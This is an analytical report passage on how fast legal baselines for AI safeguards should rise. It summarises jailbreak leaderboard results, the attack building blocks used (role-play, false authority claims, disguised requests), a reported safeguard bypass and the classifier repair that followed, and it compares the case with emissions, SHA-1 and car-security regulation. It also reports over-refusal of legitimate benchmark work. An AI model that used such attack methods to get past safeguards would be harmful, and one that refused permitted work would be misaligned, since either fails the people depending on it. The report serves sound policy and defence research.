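FAR.AI ran the same test on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, largely from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These building blocks include role-play, false claims of authority and ways of disguising the text of a request, and they combine into more than 100 million different attacks.

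The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. Attacks that did well on a few requests went on to larger rounds. The last round used 72 harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field.

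| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one field, as were nearly half of those on Gemini. The cost figures are approximate. Gemini's $278 is an average over all fields, while a separate estimate that allows for near-copies is $307 to $581 for each field where the model's defences failed. The gap between the two pairs of models is very large on any of these estimates.

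The zeros don't rule out a working attack, because a thousand failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of about three in a thousand. The $14,000 is what an attacker would probably have to spend at that rate. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which were too expensive to run on this scale but which they acknowledge can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The leaderboard therefore doesn't contradict the Institute's record of breaking everything it tested. It shows that two companies had defended against the known methods, and a large sample of their combinations, well enough that none worked reliably.

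A defence that stops published jailbreaks and combinations of them is useful for a legal baseline, even if a determined expert could still get past it. Most people who misuse a published jailbreak will copy it or combine it with another one, so a provider that stops these attacks has dealt with the most direct risk of publication.

The test also found no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human checks found that the automated grader missed a third of the real successes in biology, which may be part of the reason. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would have scored only about 67% and not counted as universal. The misses cannot have been spread that evenly, because the same test had found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI had evidently improved its protection in biology, but in the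 other four fields Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

### What filters cost

Anthropic and OpenAI both run several layers of safeguards. Anthropic's best-known layer is a set of classifiers, smaller models that read a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. In early 2025, the company reported that a first version had cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That version also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power.

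By January 2026, Anthropic's researchers had a design that needed less computing power, in which a light check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier check. They reported that it used a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the heavy check on everything, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a large provider can no longer easily use computing cost as an excuse.

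Wrong refusals remain a problem, and they are unevenly distributed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than before.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers doing legitimate technical work could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts or handed them to an older, weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, every prompt went to the older model. An average refusal rate would hide this almost completely, since most customers never send prompts like these.

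A chatbot provider can often hand a blocked request to a weaker model, which is better than refusing it outright. The door-lock company has no such fallback when its filter blocks a genuine command.

### Repairing a whole class

Fable 5 is also an example of a quick repair. The US government put the model under export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, when it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

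Eighteen days is well inside a 30-day deadline, and the model was offline in the meantime, so containment came before repair, as the response rule calls for. But a company whose flagship product is off the market works faster than most. The 99% figure also applies only to the specific technique in the report, and Anthropic did not publish a success rate for new variants. It admits that the classifier flags more harmless programming requests, but did not say how many.

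*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter against six kinds of jailbreak. Starting from one successful example of each kind, a language model wrote about a thousand imitations to train the filter. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on further attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on variants that the filter had not been trained on. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose.

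A 15-fold reduction would bring the door-lock company's 60% down to 4%, slightly better than the defence in the day-45 paper. The method also suits published attacks especially well, because a provider can get its first example of a new jailbreak from the research literature, whereas Peng and colleagues had to assume that the provider would notice one in its traffic.

Still, the models in this experiment are from 2024, and the researchers had fixed the variants in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the repaired filter. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that a determined attacker would do better than those variants. Peng and colleagues mention that outsiders had broken one of the most promising defences of the time within hours of its release. Their experiment supports a short deadline for stopping copies of a published attack, but it gives much less reason to think that a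 provider can stop the whole class of attacks in the same time.

### How long published attacks keep working

A legislator setting a deadline would want to know how long a class of jailbreaks usually keeps working after it is published. The available figures come from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner that tests for them. It runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

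The trend is encouraging, but the last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN had only three days with the model before Anthropic suspended it. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so the share that survived is unknown. He also does not say whether or when each jailbreak became public. The 130 jailbreaks might be separate methods or many versions of a few. These counts therefore do not show how long any class of jailbreak lasted, and they cover only one company's models.

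The 11 attacks that worked in June are consistent with FAR.AI's count of zero in July, because FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on three quarters of the requests in a dangerous field, and Anthropic had added the new classifier by then.

Work by Timm and colleagues suggests why classes of attack outlast individual examples. They expected providers to have blocked widely circulated prompts, so they reworded the underlying methods instead of copying public prompts word for word. The reworded attacks still worked against two flagship models in July 2026.

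### Does the Minimal Standard describe a proven baseline?

Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discoverable jailbreak built from the 67 blocks can reliably extract dangerous help from it in the five fields. The standard specifies the attacks a model must withstand and leaves the choice of defences to the provider. Timm and colleagues recommend several defences that leading developers already use: filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's reasoning or its internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. They also advise providers to test combinations of attacks, since a model that resists two methods separately may fail against the two combined.

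FAR.AI even says that failing the standard "guarantees a lack of state-of-the-art security". Whether a lawyer would agree depends on the law. Anthropic introduced its classifiers in a commercial product in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with layered defences in July 2025. By July 2026, such systems had been in commercial use for about a year, and the models they protected had passed an independent test. This is good evidence that these defences meet the German middle level, which requires proof in practice.

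The machinery guide's test of market availability is harder to pass, because nobody can buy Anthropic's complete set of safeguards. A provider can read how the layers work, but it has to collect its own examples, train its own filters and adjust them until they stop annoying customers. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on this problem by reassigning staff. That is feasible for Google and SpaceXAI but not for a start-up with twelve employees.

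FAR.AI did not switch the layers off one at a time, so its results do not show which layers a provider needs. The leaderboard ranks models only by their resistance to attack, so a provider could raise its rank by refusing far more requests than necessary. A regulator who adopted the standard would need to add a limit on unnecessary refusals.

Even so, the case against the weaker models is strong. SpaceXAI's progress in biology suggests that it could have protected the other fields better, although it would have had to refuse more legitimate questions about chemistry and software. It may have improved that protection since. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's index that uses different tests, ranks the later Grok 4.7 third. If that reflects better safeguards and not just different tests, a lagging provider caught up fairly quickly once it tried.

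The Minimal Standard is therefore reasonable evidence of a proven and obtainable baseline against known attacks in those five fields, for large companies that run their own models. A regulator applying the availability rule in July 2026 could fairly have asked such a company why its model could be broken for $58, but could not have fined it merely because an expert broke the model in seven hours with a new attack.

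### Large closed models and everything else

For the large companies, the evidence favours the availability rule, with a response deadline for attacks that use a new method. The knowledge rule would often give the same result, because newly published jailbreaks frequently combine old methods that the leading providers already have defences against. But when a method is new, the knowledge rule would put every provider in breach on the day of publication, since even the best-protected systems in the Institute's tests eventually failed against such methods. Fable 5's repair suggests that a few weeks is a realistic deadline for blocking the published technique, at least when the company treats it as an emergency.

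Open-weight models are harder to defend. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave forbidden help on 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks, while every closed frontier model did so on under 16% and the two best on under 1%. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can also remove any filter, so the safeguards that FAR.AI recommends would not stop them.

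Products that act on commands have a different problem, even when a large provider supplies the model. A content filter can recognise instructions for making a nerve agent because the text itself is dangerous, but "Open the front door" is dangerous only when a stranger says it. A better filter will not help much with that, and the adaptive tests of prompt-injection defences were discouraging.

For these products, a court or regulator should probably apply the weighing rule and require prompt containment, which for the door lock means asking for a code.

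Better measurement could change this assessment. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Companies also do not agree on what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that the attack was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

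There are already proposals for some of the measurements needed. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes a "Resilience Gap", which compares a model's behaviour under attack with its normal behaviour. The network company Cisco (2026) suggests that developers publish attack success rates for each family of attacks whenever they release a model. If all developers did this using the same tests, outsiders could see how long each family of attacks keeps working.

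To settle the question, independent testers would try each new class of attack on the same group of products on the day researchers publish it, and again after 30 days, 90 days and a year. They could adapt the attack within a fixed budget of hours and money, and would report how much of each a reliable jailbreak took, how often the products wrongly refused requests, and how much computing the defences added. After a dozen classes, a legislator would know how long the first provider usually needs to find a defence and how long the others need to follow. A short repair deadline would be fair if the first provider usually needed three weeks, but if it needed a year, the law could require little more than containment until then.

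## How fast the baseline moved in emissions, cryptography and car security

Nobody has yet tracked a dozen jailbreak classes for a year, so estimates of how fast a legal baseline can rise have to come from older fields. Rules on factory emissions, encryption and car security are all supposed to follow technical progress, and their dates are on record. The binding duty usually arrived about a decade after the knowledge behind it. A few reactions took only hours or days, but in those cases the people who had to react had seen the findings before the public did.

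### Industrial emissions: revision by calendar

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers roughly 50,000 large installations, from power stations to pig farms. Each needs a permit, and the authority that issues it must start from the best available techniques (BAT). Under the directive, techniques include how operators design, run and maintain a plant as well as its equipment. A technique is available if industry has developed it on a scale that lets the sector use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering costs and advantages. It may come from another country, as long as it is "reasonably accessible to the operator". The best techniques are those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole.

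This is close to the availability rule, but with some weighing of costs against benefits. The weighing is done once for a whole sector, so a plant can't get a laxer limit just because it is short of money. It can get one only if its location, local environment or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit. A promising method that nobody has developed commercially is an "emerging technique", and permits don't have to require it.

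A bureau of the European Commission in Seville writes a reference document for each sector. It brings together national authorities, companies and environmental groups, collects emission measurements from working plants, and derives the range of emissions that a plant achieves with the best available techniques (BAT). A committee of member states votes on the core of the document, the BAT conclusions, and the Commission adopts them as a binding decision. Authorities then have four years to update existing permits and ensure that plants comply. The Commission aims to revise each document within eight years of the previous version.

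Revision has often taken longer. The first document on large combustion plants, mostly power stations, dated from 2006. Work on its successor began in earnest with a meeting in October 2011. The member states voted in April 2017, and the Commission published the conclusions that August. Existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. By then, the limits were based largely on what good plants had been achieving about ten years earlier. Poland, which burns a lot of coal, challenged the decision. In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled it because the vote had followed the wrong rules, but kept the limits in force while the Commission repeated the procedure.

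Revisions follow a schedule, so if an engineer invents a better filter the year after publication, most plants can ignore it until the next revision. An authority may set stricter conditions sooner, and must reconsider a permit early if the pollution is serious enough, but this depends on an official who is willing to challenge the operator of the local power station.

Even so, the system seems to have worked reasonably well. The Commission reported in 2022 that industrial emissions of many air pollutants had fallen by between 40% and 75% in about 15 years. Some of that would have happened anyway, because coal plants also closed for economic reasons. In its 2020 evaluation, the Commission found that the directive was broadly effective but had done little to bring new techniques into use. Most authorities had set permit limits at the least demanding end of the allowed range.

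The 2024 reform, Directive (EU) 2024/1785, tries to correct this. Authorities must now set the strictest limits that a plant can achieve with the best techniques, and the operator has to analyse whether it can reach the demanding end of the range. The maximum fine for the worst breaches must be at least 3% of a company's annual turnover in the EU, and people whose health suffers from an illegal emission can claim compensation. A new centre in Seville assesses emerging techniques, and plants can test one under relaxed limits for up to 30 months, up from nine. But plants still ordinarily have four years to comply, and one that is rebuilding its whole process can get up to eight, so the reform should do more to strengthen protection than to speed it up.

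### Cryptography: the retirement of SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, its fingerprint. To sign a file digitally, the signer signs only its fingerprint. A forger who can make two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, can therefore get a harmless contract signed and transfer the signature to a ruinous one. SHA-1, a US federal standard from 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision by trying random files takes about 2^80 attempts.

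In February 2005 a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced an attack on SHA-1 that needed about 2^69 calculations, some two thousand times fewer than SHA-1 was designed to require. That was still too many for anyone to carry out at the time, but cryptographers treated the result as a break because SHA-1 was weaker than designed. A replacement, the SHA-2 family, was already a federal standard.

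The first official response was fairly quick. In March 2006, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical and to use SHA-2 for them after 2010 (NIST, 2022). *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011), the agency's guidance for changing algorithms, later extended the deadline to the end of 2013 for users who accepted the risk.

The guidance explains a similar extension for short signing keys. Methods for breaking those keys had improved more slowly than NIST expected, and some widely used protocols still needed them. It gives no such reason for SHA-1. Barker and Roginsky mention the reported attacks but still treat the function as having its original 80 bits of strength "for the purpose of discussion", though they warn that using it to sign certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, is very risky.

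Few websites had followed that advice when the ban took effect. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) reports that more than 98% of web certificates still used SHA-1 in February 2014, including more than 92% of those issued that year. One of them was for NIST's own website, issued three weeks after the agency's ban began. NIST replaced it after the article was published.

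The ban covered only federal agencies, but NIST must have known about it. The delay had more to do with compatibility. A certificate is useful only if visitors' computers can check it, and Windows XP could not check the newer kind until an update in 2008. Websites that switched early risked losing visitors, and waiting did them no harm until somebody forged a certificate.

Browser makers could solve this problem by refusing SHA-1 certificates from everyone on the same date. Microsoft announced it would stop accepting them by the end of 2016, and Netcraft expected this to force the change. According to SecurityWeek, the companies that issue certificates stopped using SHA-1 on 1 January 2017.

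On 23 February 2017, Google's *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (2017) presented the first practical way of producing a SHA-1 collision. A press release by Google and CWI (2017), the Dutch institute that worked on the attack, included the line "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow". A day later, NIST's *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017) pointed out that the agency had banned SHA-1 signatures more than three years earlier, but the ban had not ended their use on the web.

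SHA-1 still had other uses when researchers published stronger attacks in 2020. In December 2022, NIST announced that it would end those uses by 31 December 2030, except to read or check old material. After that date, federal agencies may not buy encryption modules that still contain SHA-1. NIST gave companies eight years to submit new versions and advised them to do so early because its testing programme often has a backlog before a deadline.

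NIST set the formal baseline in response to a theoretical attack, and its ban on signatures took effect about three years before anyone carried out a practical attack. Microsoft and the other browser makers raised the baseline that most people depended on.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Cryptographers can react much faster when nobody depends on the weakened scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system used. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public disclosure. They had known of the attack since June, so they had weeks to check the mathematics.

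On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and underlies the new US standards for resisting attacks by quantum computers. These results looked more alarming at first, because organisations are already moving to two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking some of the structured lattices that both standards rely on.

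The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day. CIRG is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Several of its members had received the results on 16 November. The panel judged that the attack falls far short of breaking the US standards, because against them it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which already need too much to be practical.

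A structured lattice has k components, each of size n. For a fixed k, the number of steps in the new attack grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, whereas cryptographers had expected nearly exponential growth. If the attack took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81, compared with a rise from 2^256 to 2^512 for an attack that took 2^n steps.

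But the real attack takes far more operations than n^(log₂ n), and the number rises steeply with k. The two standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so they never reach the sizes at which the new method would beat existing ones. CIRG estimates that breaking even the weakest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

The panel still expects the attack to improve soon, and can't yet say whether improvements will make the standards themselves easier to break. It advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the old systems. It also recommends that they choose the highest security level that is practical for them, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. Anthropic took a similar view. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum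 research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company saw no real-world risk to today's security, although the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, as Newsroom America notes.

On 3 December, three days after the results were published, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed them and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Everyone who had to follow the baseline could then know that it had not moved.

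Another set of discoveries that week went less smoothly because the public could not see them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies had told US agencies about findings that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to the new standards at once.

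On 27 October, NIST published its timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It sets federal milestones in 2030 and 2031 and disallows quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Thirty-seven days later, NIST promised a more aggressive timetable. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears that a rushed change will cost more than a planned one and take important systems down, and complains that the agency named no affected algorithms. Without knowing which algorithms are weak, a company can hardly decide what to replace first.

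### Car hacking and UN Regulation 155

In 2010 and 2011 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, showed that an attacker could take over the brakes and other functions of an ordinary car. They first did this by plugging a device into the car, and later did it remotely. They told the manufacturer, General Motors, but did not name it in public. *Wired* reported in 2015 that the company took almost five years to protect the affected cars.

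In July 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, alarmed the car industry by taking control of a Jeep over its mobile connection while a *Wired* journalist was driving it on a motorway. Three days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The company had had more than three days to develop the fix, because Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with it for about nine months. Owners had to install the update from a USB stick or visit a dealer. In the meantime, the mobile operator blocked the route into the cars, which protected even owners who ignored the recall notice.

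A United Nations working group began drafting common rules on car cybersecurity at the end of 2016. The member countries adopted the resulting UN Regulation 155 in June 2020. The EU made it compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new cars two years later. The United States does not apply it, and its road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has issued only voluntary guidance.

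Regulation 155 mostly governs how the manufacturer works. Before a manufacturer can get a new type of car approved, it needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, and the certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer has to assess the risks to each type, test its protection, watch for attacks on cars already on the road, and report to the authority at least once a year. An annex lists known threats and measures against them, but a manufacturer may use a different measure if the listed one is unsuitable or insufficient. So a new attack changes what the manufacturer has to assess without any amendment to the regulation. The EU's draft cybersecurity standard for AI works in much the same way.

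This flexibility makes the deadline vague. A manufacturer must deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", and its certificate proves that it has a procedure, not that its cars withstand attacks. The regulation also came too late for cars with older electronics. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because it did not want to redesign the car to comply, but those already on the road stayed in use.

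### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The American dispute over Kia and Hyundai cars concerns a much simpler technology, the immobiliser, an electronic part that prevents the engine from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. The EU has required one in new cars since 1998 and Canada since 2007. The US federal theft standard requires a key-locking system that prevents normal starting without the key, but not an immobiliser.

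Most manufacturers fitted immobilisers in the United States anyway. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded research body, found that immobilisers were standard on 96% of other makers' 2015 models but only 26% of Kia and Hyundai's. Videos showing how to start the unprotected Kias and Hyundais spread on social media in 2021 and 2022. Theft claims for the two makers' cars rose from 1.6 per thousand insured vehicles in the first half of 2020 to 11.2 in the first half of 2023, while the rate for other makers' cars hardly changed. Many of the thieves were teenagers, and some died in crashes or killed other people.

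The companies started fitting immobilisers to all new cars in late 2021, but this did not protect the millions already sold. In February 2023 they offered a free software update for about 8 million cars. The update did not work on some models, whose owners were given a steering-wheel lock instead. By the end of the year, only about 30% of the eligible cars had the update.

In April 2023, attorneys general from 17 states and the District of Columbia asked NHTSA to order a recall. The agency declined because it had found neither a safety defect nor a breach of the federal standard. In its view, the standard did not cover thieves who forced the ignition.

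The courts gave the standard less weight. Under federal law, a manufacturer that complies with a vehicle safety standard can still be liable at common law. In November 2023 a federal judge in California allowed most of the claims by a group of cities to proceed, although the companies blamed the thefts on criminals and social media. Owners obtained a class settlement that provided up to $145 million for their losses. In December 2025, 35 attorneys general announced a further settlement, which requires the companies to fit immobilisers to all future cars for the US market and to offer owners a metal part that protects the ignition.

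Cities, owners and state officials raised the baseline, and insurers helped by refusing to cover some models in some places. They acted because many people had learned how to steal the cars. Technical knowledge had very little to do with it, since engineers had known the remedy for decades.

### The delays side by side

The start and end points in the table differ between rows. The first row starts at the first working meeting because no single discovery prompts a revision of emission limits. The HAWK and lattice rows end with a decision by experts because neither case produced a new legal duty.

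| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission limits for existing large combustion plants | October 2011: revision begins | August 2021: plants must comply | 9 years 10 months |
| SHA-1 signatures by US agencies | February 2005: theoretical attack | End of 2013: ban | 8 years 10 months |
| SHA-1 web certificates | February 2005 | January 2017: companies stop issuing them | 11 years 10 months |
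| SHA-1 in all remaining uses | February 2005 | End of 2030: retirement | 25 years 10 months |
| HAWK | July 2026: attack published | July 2026: designers withdraw it | 17 hours |
| Lattice standards | 30 November 2026: attack published | 3 December 2026: NIST keeps the standards | 3 days |
| Cybersecurity of new car types in the EU | August 2011: remote attack published | July 2022: Regulation 155 binds | 10 years 11 months |
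| The hacked Jeep | July 2015: attack published | July 2015: recall | 3 days |
| Kia and Hyundai immobilisers | Mid-2022: theft method widespread | December 2025: settlement with the states | About 3 years 6 months |

At the pace of the SHA-1 signature ban, the door-lock company would have until the end of 2035 to install its defence.

The people involved reacted less quickly than the short times suggest, because they had notice before publication. HAWK's designers had weeks of private notice, the lattice experts had two weeks and Fiat Chrysler had about nine months. A provider that is expected to react within days of publication should therefore be told of the attack earlier. The EU's Code partly provides for this, since evaluators working under it may have to wait up to 30 business days before they publish.

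The delays also had different causes. Seville's working group needed years to collect data and negotiate, websites waited for browsers to act, and the UN started drafting only after the Jeep hack. None of these causes was a technical limit on how fast the change could happen. SHA-2 was ready before the first attack on SHA-1, and immobilisers were common long before the first theft video.

### Which lessons survive the comparison

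A filter that removes most of the sulphur from a chimney's emissions this year will remove about as much next year, because no one is trying to defeat it. Regulators can therefore use ten-year-old measurements, and although a delay allows several years of avoidable pollution, the eventual rule can still be useful. A jailbreak filter can lose most of its value as soon as a skilled attacker adapts to it, as happened to most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. An eight-year revision cycle would give AI providers a list of obsolete filters.

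Seville's method for setting limits is more useful than its timetable. The working group bases them on what the best plants achieve rather than on the sector average. A regulator could do the same with independent tests of AI models, provided it repeated the tests every few months. It should also take the problem of lax permits seriously, because if it published a range of acceptable attack success rates, most providers would probably aim for the worst figure.

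Cryptographers can say exactly what counts as a break. Two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint prove one, and anyone can check them in a second. The lattice panel could count the operations an attack needs and compare that number with what any computer could perform. Jailbreaks have no comparable test, because the result depends on the requests, the grader and how long the attacker keeps trying. An expert panel could still give an opinion on a jailbreak on the day of publication, but it would first need access to the main products to run the attack on them.

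Early sharing is also riskier with jailbreaks. A criminal could not use the lattice papers without a quantum computer far larger than any that exists, but a working jailbreak may be a paragraph of text that any panel member could leak.

The lack of a replacement matters even more. When SHA-1 was broken, agencies could move to a function that remains secure more than twenty years later. A provider that abandons a broken jailbreak filter may have nothing better to install. The panel's advice on the lattice standards fits that situation quite well. It was to keep a weakened safeguard if the alternative is weaker still, add a second one that works on a different principle, and make both easy to replace. For an AI provider, this favours using separate filters and counts against switching one off merely because an expert has got past it.

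Websites took a decade to replace SHA-1, even with a good alternative available, because they depended on their visitors' software. Providers will no doubt cite that delay when they ask for more time, but a provider that hosts its own model has no such dependence. SHA-1 is better evidence that a deadline needs someone who will refuse the outdated product. Websites responded to Microsoft's date for refusing SHA-1, while NIST's ban barely affected them.

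The secret findings of December 2026 suggest how to handle a jailbreak class too dangerous to publish. An authority that only tells providers to hurry will cause the confusion that Soghoian describes. It could instead order a specific precaution, such as a code for opening doors, without revealing the attack.

Cars' security record is explained in good part by how hard they are to update. Fiat Chrysler had to post USB sticks to owners, and Kia and Hyundai could not add a missing immobiliser by software. Most AI providers don't have this excuse, but developers of open-weight models do. For them the immobiliser is the right comparison, because the protection has to be in place when the product is released. The blocked mobile connection is a good precedent for containing an attack on a hosted product before repairing it.

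The Kia and Hyundai dispute is the closest parallel to attacks on AI, because it involved adversaries, a method that spread online, and an official standard that did not mention the missing safeguard. NHTSA applied something like the consensus rule and found no breach, while the cities could point out that nearly every other manufacturer fitted immobilisers. The residents in the door-lock example would have a similar but weaker argument on day 400. They could cite only two of four comparable makers, rather than 96% of an industry, and a few months of use, rather than the twenty years for which immobilisers had been in use.

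## Who decides that the baseline has risen

The American road safety agency and a federal judge reached different conclusions about Kia and Hyundai's missing immobilisers, but both may have been right because they applied different laws. A provider facing a new class of jailbreak may get even more answers, because a court, a data protection authority, the EU's AI Office and a standards committee could each take a view, and none can decide the matter for the others.

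Deciding that the baseline has risen requires a technical finding that the attack works and, under most of the rules, that a defence exists. It also requires a legal decision that the provider must act on that finding. The people best able to make the technical finding mostly have no power over the legal decision.

### Courts and data protection authorities

A court can make the lock company pay damages and order it to hand over internal test results that no outside researcher would see. But it acts only when somebody sues, and its view of a particular filter is a finding of fact. If one court finds that a competent lock maker would have installed the filter by day 400, another court may hear different experts in a case against another lock maker and find the opposite. An appeal court's interpretation of "state of the art" guides later cases, but its opinion of a product usually does not.

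Judges rely on experts for technical knowledge. A German court normally chooses its own expert. In England and the United States each side usually hires one, although an English expert's first duty is to the court. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), American federal judges have screened scientific evidence by asking, among other things, whether the method is testable, how often it errs and how widely specialists accept it. Jailbreak evidence should do well on testability but badly on error rates, because the attack success rate depends so much on the grader. Experts without ties to the industry may also be hard to find, since many of the people who understand these safeguards have built them or sell tests to the companies that build them.

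Data protection authorities can move much faster. On 30 March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, ten days after a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details. The order also rested on other grounds, such as missing age checks. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. So an authority can impose containment within days. EU law guarantees these authorities' independence, but their power covers only personal data, and few of them employ people who can attack a language model.

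### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. National authorities can't do so, though they can ask the Commission to act. The Future of Life Institute sets out the main powers in an overview of the Act's enforcement rules:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
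- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
- Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures, including the model's withdrawal from the market.

It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

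The European Commission's power to evaluate models is potentially its most useful one for jailbreaks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the access can cover model weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. An evaluator with that access could turn off the safeguards one at a time to see which of them stops an attack, which FAR.AI did not do for its leaderboard.

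The European Commission's *Article 93*, in its online edition of the Act, lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to reduce systemic risks. To get a provider to strengthen a weak safeguard, the Commission therefore has to use the clause on mitigation measures, which applies only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level. It can also restrict the model or fine the provider for breaching Article 55, but before a fine it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its findings. In an urgent case, it can first order interim measures based on a provisional finding of infringement and keep the model off the market.

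The Office gets scientific help from a panel of 60 experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most work in academia, according to the European Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from any job or contract with a provider if it could affect their independence, and makes their declarations of interest public. A simple majority, 31 members if all seats are filled, can send a formal alert to the Office, which then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. With the backing of a third of its members, the panel can ask the Office to request information from a provider, but the Office may refuse.

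The AI Act's scientific panel is the nearest thing in EU law to a body that could declare a class of jailbreaks serious. But under Article 90, it can issue an alert about a model's risks only if it suspects a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". A jailbreak that reliably extracts help with a biological weapon would probably qualify, but one that makes a smart lock open a front door probably would not. The lock company could still complain to the AI Office about the model's supplier, because the Act gives that right to companies that build a general-purpose model into their own systems.

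### The first enforcement test

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it got its powers. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

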